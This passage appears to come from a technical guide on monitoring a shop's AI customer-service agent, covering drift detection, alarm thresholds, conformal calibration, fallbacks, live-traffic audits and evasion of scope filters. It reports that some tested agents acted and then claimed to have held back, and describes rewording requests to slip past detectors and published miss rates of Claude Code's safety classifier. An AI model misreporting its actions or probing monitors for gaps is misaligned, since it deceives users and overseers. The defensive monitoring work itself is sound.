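In the question test, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model. A monitor without any human labels never raised an alarm in the image test. In repeated runs of the question test without a harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm at any point stayed below the 15% target.

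The combined method improves modestly on human labels alone. In the question test, it needed about 220 human labels to raise the alarm after the error rate passed the limit, compared with 250 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1, it needed about 170. A poor labelling model can delay the alarm if η is fixed, so adjusting η matters.

The monitor can also be slow because it uses the average error rate since the start. Suppose the agent has a 5% error rate for 300 days, and the rate then jumps to 15%. If the shop tolerates a rise of two points, the average takes 75 days to pass the limit, even with perfect information. The shop could restart the monitor every quarter, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 15% per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year could reach 48%.

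### Seasons and changes in the mix

In December, questions about returning gifts will set off an alarm on topics, and probably one on novelty scores. Bourazas's remedy for correlated data also helps. The shop fits a model of the normal pattern, including weekends and holidays, and applies the cumulative sum to the difference between observed and predicted values. This requires data from earlier years. In its first December, the shop can only expect the alarm and have staff read a sample of the messages.

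The shop should also compare results within each topic. Suppose the agent hands over 15% of questions about furniture deliveries and 5% of all others. If furniture questions then grow to a tenth of all messages, the overall handover rate rises from about 5% to 6%. This matches the shift in the cumulative sum example, even though the agent handles each topic as well as before. The shop may need more staff for furniture questions, but it doesn't need to repair the agent.

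### A baseline that is out of date

A baseline from launch becomes less useful as the shop's products and customers change, and eventually it triggers constant alarms. But replacing it automatically with recent data makes gradual drift hard to detect. Suppose the handover rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 5% to about 10% over a year. If the shop compares each day with the previous four weeks, the difference is only about 0.25 percentage points. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum will rarely reach its limit.

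The shop can keep both baselines, a recent one to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow drift. It should replace the fixed baseline only after people have checked that the agent's current behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise, the new baseline could make a year of worsening results count as normal. Narayanan and Nagaraj require a baseline to cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual cases, and have people review at least 10% of its runs.

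### An unannounced update of the underlying model

A provider can replace or adjust the model behind an agent even when the deployer changes nothing. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend checking the model version through the provider's API regularly, as often as every hour for the riskiest agents. If the version changes, they recommend suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and building a new one. They also treat any edit to the system prompt as a change of model.

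A version check won't detect a model change if the provider keeps the same name. The shop can look for such changes by replaying a fixed set of saved conversations every day, with recorded tool responses in place of live ones. These inputs stay the same, so a lasting change in the agent's calls or replies must come from the model or the software around it. A single difference is weak evidence of a change, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

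The shop can also use live traffic to check for model changes. An update to the agent's model can't change what customers write in their first messages that day. If steps and handovers change in every topic at once while first messages look the same as before, the model is a more likely cause than the customers. For this comparison, the shop needs an embedding model whose version it controls, since an update to the embedding model would shift every novelty score.

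### A stable rate that hides changed reasons

An output rate can stay the same while the decisions behind it change. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an agent that always approves 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons, which someone could exploit. The same could happen with the shop's refunds. Suppose 100 customers ask for a refund on a missing parcel, and the tracking page lists 60 of the parcels as lost. At first, the agent refunds only those 60 customers. Later, it refunds 45 of them and 15 others who merely sound upset. The refund rate is still 60%, but 30 of the 100 decisions are now wrong.

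Narayanan and Nagaraj look for such changes by applying their embedding test to the agent's written reasoning. In a simulation with 17 agents, the test flagged all seven whose reasoning had drifted and none of the other ten. However, the embeddings were artificial and the drift was large, so the result is only weak evidence that the test would work on real reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj also note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

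The shop's records of what the agent did are more reliable evidence. From them, the shop can track the refund rate separately for parcels listed as lost, delivered and in transit, along with the share of refunds for which the agent opened the tracking page first. In the example, the refund rate for lost parcels falls from 100% to 75%, and the rate for the others rises from zero to 37.5%.

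## Setting thresholds and choosing what the agent does after an alarm

Every detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm and a fallback for the agent to follow afterward. Both choices depend on how rare real problems are and on what the agent is about to do.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests and 2% of them, or 200, are out of scope. A filter that catches 95% of these and has a 5% false alarm rate flags 190 out-of-scope requests and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, so only 28% of its 680 alarms are right. If the false alarm rate drops to 1% and the filter still catches 95%, it raises 98 false alarms, and 66% of its alarms are right.

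In general, let π be the share of requests that are out of scope, c the share of these that the filter catches, and f its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

When out-of-scope requests are rare (π is small), the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alarms that are correct much more than the catch rate c does. Even if the stricter filter caught only 80% of out-of-scope requests, 62% of its alarms would be correct.

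Small changes in f also affect the workload. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for malicious and unwanted email. When 2% of the email was bad, lowering one filter's false alarm rate from about 0.8% to 0.6% cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

### Thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a request is out of scope, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_f, and accepting it has an expected cost of pC_m. Flagging is cheaper when

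p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

Suppose a false alarm costs the shop $3 because the customer has to write again or wait for staff. If the agent answers an out-of-scope question, the shop loses about $1, counting computing costs and mild embarrassment. The agent should therefore flag a question when the probability that it is out of scope exceeds 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If the agent refunds a $57 toaster that the customer bought elsewhere, the shop loses $57, so the threshold for flagging a refund request is 3/(3 + 57), or 5%.

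If a message has a 30% probability of being out of scope, the agent should therefore answer it but not issue a refund automatically. On average, flagging the message costs $2.10 in either case, while accepting it costs $0.30 for an answer and $17.10 for a refund. The threshold also depends on the refund amount, and rises to 38% for a $5 refund.

The shop's software has to apply these different thresholds, because the model may not be more careful with riskier actions. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues found that when declining was right, models declined about as often on tasks that would change something (63%) as on tasks that only involved getting information (62%).

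The formula requires a probability, and a novelty score isn't one. A scope filter's output can also be too high if half of its training messages were off-topic, as they were for the Singapore agency's filter. To correct this, the shop converts the output to odds and multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, the real odds that a message is out of scope. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the multiplication reduces to 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 16%. The 75% threshold for answers then corresponds to an output of about 0.993, and the 5% threshold for refunds to about 0.72.

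*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. In simulations, the rule failed when the model's estimates of its own success were badly calibrated.

The right threshold also depends on the workload. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can, when staffing is tight, adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate. When staff are busy, a false alarm delays other customers, so C_f rises and the threshold should rise with it. For large refunds, C_m is usually high enough that the threshold stays low anyway.

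### Conformal calibration

A new shop has too few out-of-scope examples to estimate probabilities. Conformal calibration needs only normal examples and limits the false alarm rate for any score. The shop finalizes the detector, then scores n fresh messages that staff have confirmed as normal and that played no part in building it. For a new message with score s, it computes

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

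The detector flags a message if its p-value is at most the chosen false alarm rate α. With 999 calibration messages and α = 1%, it flags a message if no more than nine calibration messages scored at least as high as that message. With fewer than 99 calibration messages, the p-value is always above 1%, so the detector never flags anything.

The method works because a normal new message is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, apart from ties, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new message and the calibration messages could swap places without changing the probabilities.

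The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce too many false alarms. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent normal cases, according to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026). If the true rate were higher than 5%, the chance that none of the 59 exceeded the threshold would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. For a rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 cases. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 and having people review everything until then.

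Calibration can't improve a poor score. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was malicious, it used only 11 different values. A threshold chosen in the usual way for a 1% false alarm rate produced a rate of 4%. Conformal calibration lowered this to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails caught fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, which used ten values, that share fell from 89% to 56%. Averaging three GPT-4o runs, sampled with some randomness, gave finer scores and raised the share caught to 73%. Anyone who uses a language model as a scope filter should check how many different scores it gives.

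### How drift breaks the guarantee

Drift breaks exchangeability. If it changes the probability of any set of normal messages by at most ε, the limit on the false alarm rate rises from α to α + ε. Suppose that in December, 5% of normal messages are questions about returning gifts, which the shop's July calibration set lacked. If all of them score above the threshold, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 6%.

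In one test by Bista and colleagues, a filter calibrated for a 1% false alarm rate on one collection of legitimate email had a 2.1% rate on another. The shop should therefore recalibrate when its customers' messages change, and after any change to the detector, including its prompt. It should also sample the calibration messages at random. If staff confirm only the easy ones, the calibration set will lack slangy messages like the one about the birthday parcel, and the detector will flag too many messages of that kind.

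Since false alarm rates can differ between languages, the shop should calibrate each language separately if it has enough messages. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks messages between AI agents that manage energy systems, calibrates six types of claim separately.

### How alarms accumulate during a run

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a normal run has a false alarm rate f and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

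1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, a 50-step run has a 39% chance of being interrupted, and a six-step refund has a chance of about 6%. Steps in a real run are rarely independent, since a page that looks odd at one step may look odd at every step. Without independence, the chance for 50 steps can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The table compares ways to keep the chance of an interruption low.

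| Method | Normal 50-step runs interrupted | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% false alarm rate at every step | 39% if steps are independent | Too many interruptions |
| A 0.1% rate at every step | At most 5% | More misses, and at least 999 calibration examples |
| A threshold on each run's highest score | 5%, or another chosen rate | Needs complete normal runs |
| A 1% rate, checked only before one irreversible action | 1% | Wrong answers go unchecked |
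| Evidence combined across steps | 5%, or another chosen rate | Needs labelled failures and may react too late |

To use the highest score, the shop records it for each of several hundred normal runs and sets a threshold that only 5% of those runs exceed. The calibration must use whole runs rather than individual steps to account for the length of the runs and the dependence between steps.

Checking only before irreversible actions is simpler. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed 1,209 recorded normal runs of an older Claude model, which made 8,761 tool calls. A rule requiring approval for every call that could change something would have stopped the agent 1.57 times per run, compared with 7.2 times for a rule covering every call. Asking a person each time would still be too much for most shops. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate, run at those points instead, would raise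 about 1.6 false alarms per 100 runs. Before a refund, it can also check everything the agent has read so far, including the tracking page.

Combining evidence can reveal a run in which several steps are slightly odd but none is odd enough to trigger an alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, compute a ratio after each step:

M_t = p(scores so far | run fails) / p(scores so far | run succeeds).

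Suppose each of three steps is three times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, whatever came before it. The likelihood ratio for the three steps together is then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the probabilities are exact, raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate for the whole run at or below α, however long the run is. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, so the three steps together would raise an alarm, although no single step would.

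The probabilities are estimates, and the fixed threshold sometimes produced too many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also set the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful run. On one question-answering test with a 40% limit on false alarms, their method caught 78% of failures with a false alarm rate of 31%. A threshold on each run's worst single score caught 36% of them with a false alarm rate of 12%, and both false alarm rates are far too high for a shop.

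A single threshold calibrated on whole sequences may be enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that this simpler method was competitive with *E-valuator* and raised alarms earlier, after about half the steps of a wrong mathematical solution. The delay was measured only for failures that a method detected, so a method that caught extra failures late would look slower. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps detected over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while scores based on the solving model's own token probabilities detected about half.

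### Joining several detectors

The shop can raise an alarm when any of its detectors flags a request, or only when all of them do. Suppose it has two detectors, each with a 2% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate.

| Rule | False alarm rate if independent | Possible range | Miss rate if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.96% | 2% to 4% | 4% | 0% to 20% |
| All | 0.04% | 0% to 2% | 36% | 20% to 40% |

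Combining detectors by either rule helps less when they make similar mistakes. An embedding comparison and a novelty score may both miss the request to refund a toaster bought elsewhere, so the "any" rule won't catch it. They may also both wrongly flag the birthday parcel, and requiring all detectors to agree won't prevent that false alarm.

"Any" suits refunds, because a miss is expensive and the detectors may look for different problems. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 2%, the shop can limit each of the two detectors to 1%. *GridAnchor* uses a less strict correction. It sorts the p-values of m checks from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which

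p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q · i/m,

and flags the i checks with the lowest p-values. With four checks and q = 5%, the limits are 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. If the two lowest p-values are 2% and 2.4%, this rule flags both, while a fixed limit of 1.25% flags neither. If every input is normal and the checks are independent, the chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%.

The "all" rule suits disruptive fallbacks, such as ending a conversation. It can also save money, because the second detector checks only what the first one flags. If the filter that raised 680 alarms were paired with an independent second filter with the same error rates, about 205 alarms would remain, of which 88% would be right, and the pair would still catch 90% of out-of-scope requests. The real gain would probably be smaller, since two language models may misread the same messages.

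### Choosing a fallback

Flehmig and colleagues point out that a novelty alarm doesn't show what the unfamiliar input will lead to. The fallback should therefore depend on what triggered the alarm and what the agent has already done.

| Fallback | When the shop might use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A customer asks for an essay | Turning away a customer after a false alarm |
| Ask | A customer has two orders and doesn't say which to cancel | Useless questions, or no reply |
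| Continue with read-only tools | The tracking page has a new layout | A wrong answer or a leak of private data |
| Hand over to a person | A heater has scorched a carpet | A long queue, or staff who lack the context |
| Stop and undo | The agent has changed the wrong order | Work left half done, or later changes lost |

**Asking** the user takes little effort, but agents often don't do it well. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases on information tasks. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information,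 but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

Agents usually follow clear instructions to check first. On action tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action beforehand, and in 16% when the user told them to act. The shop can therefore specify when its agent must ask.

The agent's question should also be easy to answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) examined 227 runs that ended with a question. In 120 of them, the agent only asked for permission, and 97.5% of these were resolved after approval. In the other 107, the agent offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, so a plain "yes" might not have been enough. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes questions with fixed options and a default if nobody answers in time. For a cancellation or refund,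 the default should be to do nothing.

**Continuing with read-only tools** lets the agent make progress while it waits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes reducing an agent's autonomy in stages, by restricting its tools and the number of steps before the next check. After an alarm about the tracking page, the shop's software could disable refunds but leave the order lookup available. The agent's replies still need checking, because it could give a customer the wrong delivery date or someone else's address, and the shop can't take back an address once the customer has seen it.

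**Handing over** to a person works best early. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a randomized field experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. It compared chats that an AI agent started and a person took over with similar chats that people handled throughout.

| Reason for the handover | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating, out of 5 |
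|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| A worker decided to step in | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |

Alarms about frustration tended to come late in the chat, and workers who took over after these alarms wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Angrier customers may explain part of the difference, because the reasons for handover were not randomly assigned. The agent was also an early one. Still, the shop has good reason to hand over when the agent first gets stuck, without waiting for the customer to complain.

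*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the person who takes over the original request word for word, what the agent has done and tried, the reason for the alarm, the saved state of the run, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. For a refund, the most important fact is whether the payment has already gone out.

### When stopping is harmful

A fallback that works for one agent can fail when many need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars treat these as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports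 that stopped cars blocked intersections and that Waymo suspended its service.

The shop could face a similar spike when the delivery company redesigns its page. The shop's software should group alarms with the same cause, so staff can examine the new page once instead of answering the same question hundreds of times.

Stopping can also harm a single customer. In *AgentAbstain*, agents cancelled a flight before pointing out a problem with the rebooking. The shop's agent might similarly cancel an order for a lamp and stop before ordering the replacement, which then sells out. The agent should reserve the replacement before cancelling the original. If an alarm goes off between two linked steps, the software should bring the order to a safe state or pass it to a person immediately.

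The agent also has to tell the customer what happened. When Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks they should have declined, the agents held back without clearly saying so in 17.8% of runs. In another 2.6%, the agents acted and then claimed to have held back. The shop can avoid this by having its software write the status message from the record of completed tool calls.

**Undoing** an action is possible less often than it seems. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes between reversible actions, actions that an agent can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message and then a correction, and irreversible actions, such as completing a payment. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read into their least reversible class. These are draft labels, and a reviewer agreed with only about half of those in a sample,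 usually rating the rest of the sampled tools as harder to undo.

Even restoring a saved copy can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, it erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a further decision about how to resolve them. If the shop's agent changes the wrong delivery address and a colleague then adds a note to the order, the software should restore only the address. If someone has edited the address since the agent changed it, a person should decide which version is right.

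## Measuring accuracy on live traffic

To set thresholds based on costs, the shop needs to know how often its detectors are wrong on its own traffic. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that error rate, and the shop's records of past alarms contain almost none of the cases the detectors missed.

### Why benchmark scores differ from live accuracy

A filter's miss rate on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's fixed mix of cases, which may not match live traffic. Suppose a shop's filter misses 2% of requests for essays or code and 50% of requests about other shops' goods. If a benchmark has nine essay or code requests for every one about other shops' goods, the filter misses about 7% overall. If the shop's customers send equal numbers of both, it misses 26%. Seegmiller and Preum found that real prompts differ between periods, user groups and places, so the live mix also keeps changing.

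Many benchmarks take their normal and abnormal texts from different sources. A detector can then score well by recognizing the source, as T3 may have done when it separated social media posts from instructions to an assistant.

Boundary cases are often scarce too, although detectors make many of their errors on them. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested ways to decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. One method made no false matches among randomly paired names, but it matched 4.6% of unrelated names that shared a distinctive word. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), a classifier flagged 17% of the valid arguments in a standard collection as fallacies. When the valid arguments used the same kinds of reasoning as the fallacies, it flagged 57%.

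### Misses that nobody sees

Staff read flagged messages, so the shop learns about its false alarms. Accepted messages go to the agent, and usually nobody reads them unless the customer complains. A customer who asks for an essay and gets one has no reason to complain, so the shop doesn't learn that it missed an out-of-scope request.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that handles transactions. An automatic check reported no failures in 100 rounds of conversation, but people who read the same rounds confirmed 23 distinct defects. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), several kinds of check together flagged 55 of 107 agent sessions, whereas monitoring only the record of the agent's actions would have flagged six.

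Reviewing more flagged cases doesn't solve this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average over selectively reviewed cases can stay biased however many cases people review, because the reason for choosing a case is related to its outcome.

An alarm can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a lending model on records from human loan officers. The records showed whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

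A person can usually check a scope filter's decisions by reading the declined messages. Checking a detector that stops runs it expects to fail is harder, because no one sees whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The shop can replay stopped runs in a sandbox and report a range to account for those it can't replay. If it stops 100 runs and replays 70, of which 49 succeed, then between 49 and 79 of the stops were unnecessary.

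The shop could also measure accuracy by letting a random share of flagged cases continue, perhaps one in 50 questions, but it should not do this with refunds. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* recommends adding this kind of randomness to live systems, using fraud models at the payment company Stripe as an example.

### An audit with a worked example

To estimate both error rates, the shop can audit a random sample of its traffic:

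1. It separates a month's messages into those the filter accepted and those it flagged.
2. It draws a random sample from each group, at rates it has fixed in advance.
3. It shuffles the two samples together and hides the filter's verdicts. Staff then label each message using the boundary document.
4. It weights each label by the number of messages it represents. If the shop sampled one message in 20, each label counts 20 times.
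5. It reports each error rate with an interval.

Suppose the filter handles 50,000 messages in a month.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 48,000 | 2,000 |
| Messages labelled | 2,400 (one in 20) | 400 (one in 5) |
| Out of scope in the sample | 12 | 240 |
| Estimated out of scope in all traffic | 240 | 1,200 |

The filter's estimated miss rate is 240 / (240 + 1,200), or 17%. The other 160 flagged messages in the sample were acceptable and represent 800 false alarms. About 47,760 accepted messages were also acceptable, so the false alarm rate is 800 / (800 + 47,760), or 1.6%.

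Without the weights, the same labels would give a miss rate of 12 / (12 + 240), or 5%, and a false alarm rate of 6%. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a real audit in which weighting also made a difference. Reviewers checked 90 of 1,400 labels, oversampling the categories that most needed checking, and changed two, or 2.2% of the sample. The estimated rate for all 1,400 labels was 0.85%.

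The 95% interval for the shop's miss rate runs from about 9% to 26%. Nearly all of this uncertainty arises because the shop found only 12 misses. To halve the width of the interval, the shop would have to label about four times as many accepted messages. The interval for the false alarm rate is much narrower, at 1.5% to 1.8%.

Some labels will be doubtful. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), an audit of a program that classifies changes to security rules, left out cases that the reviewer couldn't decide and reported how common they were. The shop can also calculate how much its own undecided cases could change the miss rate. If staff can't decide on six more of the accepted messages, counting all six as misses raises the rate from 17% to 23%.

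### Where to spend the labels

A small pilot can show which group needs more labels. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a pilot audit of one model's labels on LinkedIn data found 62 misses and 8 false positives among 350 records. After weighting, misses outnumbered false positives 22 to 1, so the method drew its next sample only from unflagged records.

The shop can also divide accepted messages by novelty score and sample more heavily from those just below the threshold. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in a similar way. The estimate stays valid even if the confidence is misleading, as long as the sampling within each group is random and the weights match the groups' real sizes. Every message, including those with the lowest scores, needs some chance of selection.

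Customers' behaviour can also help staff find failures. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, users repeated their request after 51.5% of failed turns and 12.6% of successful ones. The shop could review a larger share of the conversations with repeated requests, but it would have to give them less weight when estimating accuracy.

Labelling every case can make results less reliable if staff can't keep up. Ao and colleagues simulated a review queue for choosing among four versions of a service. In the busiest setting with one reviewer, sending 40% of cases for review led to a reliable choice in 165 of 200 simulations. Sending every case never led to a reliable choice and left an average of about 13,000 cases waiting.

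Models can label many more messages than people, and the shop can correct for the models' errors using a sample labeled by people, as it does when monitoring drift. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default when there is money for them, with a panel of model judges as an extra check.

### When the audit finds no misses

The calculation that gave 299 calibration cases for a 1% false alarm rate also works for misses. If n random accepted messages contain no misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of misses is about 3/n. If the shop labels 3,000 randomly chosen accepted messages and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that misses make up less than about 0.1% of accepted messages. The limit is much higher for small samples. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no genuine false alarms among 25 apparent ones, so the upper limit on the share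 that were genuine is about 12%.

The 0.1% is a share of accepted messages, not a miss rate. In the example, at most 48 of the 48,000 accepted messages would be misses. With 1,200 out-of-scope messages caught, the miss rate would be at most about 4% (48 of 1,248).

A sample with no misses is weak evidence if out-of-scope messages are very rare. If one message in 2,000 is out of scope, a filter that accepts everything still has a 22% chance of showing no misses in 3,000 messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about safety tests. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass 520 tests without a failure 59% of the time, and a system with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77% of the time. Passing all 520 therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two rates.

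### Planted cases

For rare problems, the shop can plant test cases instead of waiting for real ones. It can insert off-topic requests into copies of real conversations, or alter tool responses by changing a price to cents or returning another customer's order. Since the shop knows what it planted, it can count the misses directly. It should keep refunds in the sandbox during these tests and leave the test results out of its live statistics.

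The largest published example concerns auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode uses a classifier to check many of the agent's actions before they run, so users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research company replaced one approval request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The 1,053 paid testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

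The shop can test its labellers in the same way. In the fallacy study, the researchers hid eight known fallacies among the arguments three people were checking, and each person caught six or seven. If the labellers overlook a similar share of out-of-scope messages, the audit will underestimate the miss rate.

Planted cases cover only the problems that someone thought of, and they can't show how often a problem occurs in normal use. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) found defects in 42% of 10,000 agent turns in a test with planted traps, but warns against reading this figure as a production failure rate.

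Planted cases may also be too easy to detect. *Jarvis* (2026) tested an agent that listens to group conversations and corrects mistakes. A researcher planted errors in each session and might have worded them in ways that suited the agent, so the team also examined 32 errors that participants made on their own. The agent handled a similar share of these. The shop can likewise compare the agent's results on planted cases with its results on the out-of-scope messages found in the shop's audit.

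Alarms on cases without a planted fault need checking before anyone counts them as false. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the judges had correctly found an unplanted error in 22 of the 25 apparent false alarms.

### Requests, steps and whole runs

Error rates depend on whether the shop counts requests, steps or whole runs. False alarms add up over a run, so the shop should report the rate per run, which shows how many customers the detector interrupts.

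It should also sample whole runs at random and base its confidence intervals on the number of runs, since steps in the same run are not independent.

An alarm also has to come in time. Suppose 20 runs each contain a wrong refund, and the detector flags 16 of them, but six only after the money has gone out. It found 80% of the bad runs but could have prevented only half of the refunds. For refunds, the shop should count a late alarm as a miss, though the alarm may still help staff correct the mistake.

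The shop therefore has to test the detector using only the information available at each step. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition to detect errors in conversations with robots and voice assistants, scores detectors both on ready-made segments and in a simulation of live use. For gradual changes, a useful measure is the average time to an alarm, which Zhang and colleagues use in their work on drift.

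The shop should report results separately for each language, user group and task. If 2% of its customers write in Hindi, a random sample of 3,000 messages contains about 60 in Hindi. Even if the shop finds no misses among those 60, misses could still make up about 5% of all Hindi messages. It should therefore sample more Hindi messages and adjust the weights in its overall estimate to account for the oversampling.

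### Published results from deployed systems

Few operators publish error rates for detectors in use. Anthropic's figures for auto mode are among the most detailed, and most appear in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear.

| Cases tested | Result |
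|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% misses |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% misses |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% misses |
| 253 actions in tasks with unclear limits | 81% misses |

The false alarm rate is the table's best estimate of live accuracy because it comes from a large amount of real traffic, though only from one company's staff. It is a rate per tool call. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, but that figure also counts correct blocks.

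The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It is based on 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The 17% comes from this small selected set, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic.

Their own 81% isn't a live rate either, because they chose ambiguous tasks. But their test revealed a gap that testing the classifier alone would miss. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without a check, and 37% of the actions that changed something were such edits. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable ones. The shop should likewise include actions that bypass its detectors when it calculates a miss rate.

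Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. To estimate how often such harm occurs across all sessions, Anthropic would also have to examine a random sample of unflagged ones.

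## Requests and content made to look in scope

An audit of ordinary traffic measures how often a detector misses out-of-scope requests from customers who aren't trying to evade it. Some people will word a request to get past the detector, perhaps to use a language model for free or get a refund they aren't owed. Others may put misleading text on a page the agent reads.

### Why a low miss rate does not carry over

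Someone can find a detector's errors by trying many wordings of an out-of-scope request and keeping those the agent accepts. In the example audit, the shop's filter missed 17% of out-of-scope messages. If each new wording independently had a 17% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten would get through 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could be lower, because a filter may recognize a request for an essay however it is worded, or higher, because people learn from refusals. Once one wording works, other people can copy it.

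Novelty scores have the same weakness. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested image networks that recognize ten kinds of object and should have low confidence in anything else. One network, trained to have low confidence on a large collection of other images, detected photographs of new kinds of object with an AUROC of 0.92. The researchers then searched for small changes to these photographs that would raise the network's confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, which is hardly visible, lowered the AUROC to 0.11. The network usually had higher confidence on the altered photographs than on real examples of its ten classes.

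### Do hostile inputs have to be unusual?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that ordinary requests, however varied, occupy a fairly small region of embedding space, and that a hostile prompt should fall outside it because it has to depart from natural language to exploit a weakness in the model. If this is right, a detector that knows only normal text can catch attacks nobody has seen before, while a filter trained on known attacks always lags behind new ones.

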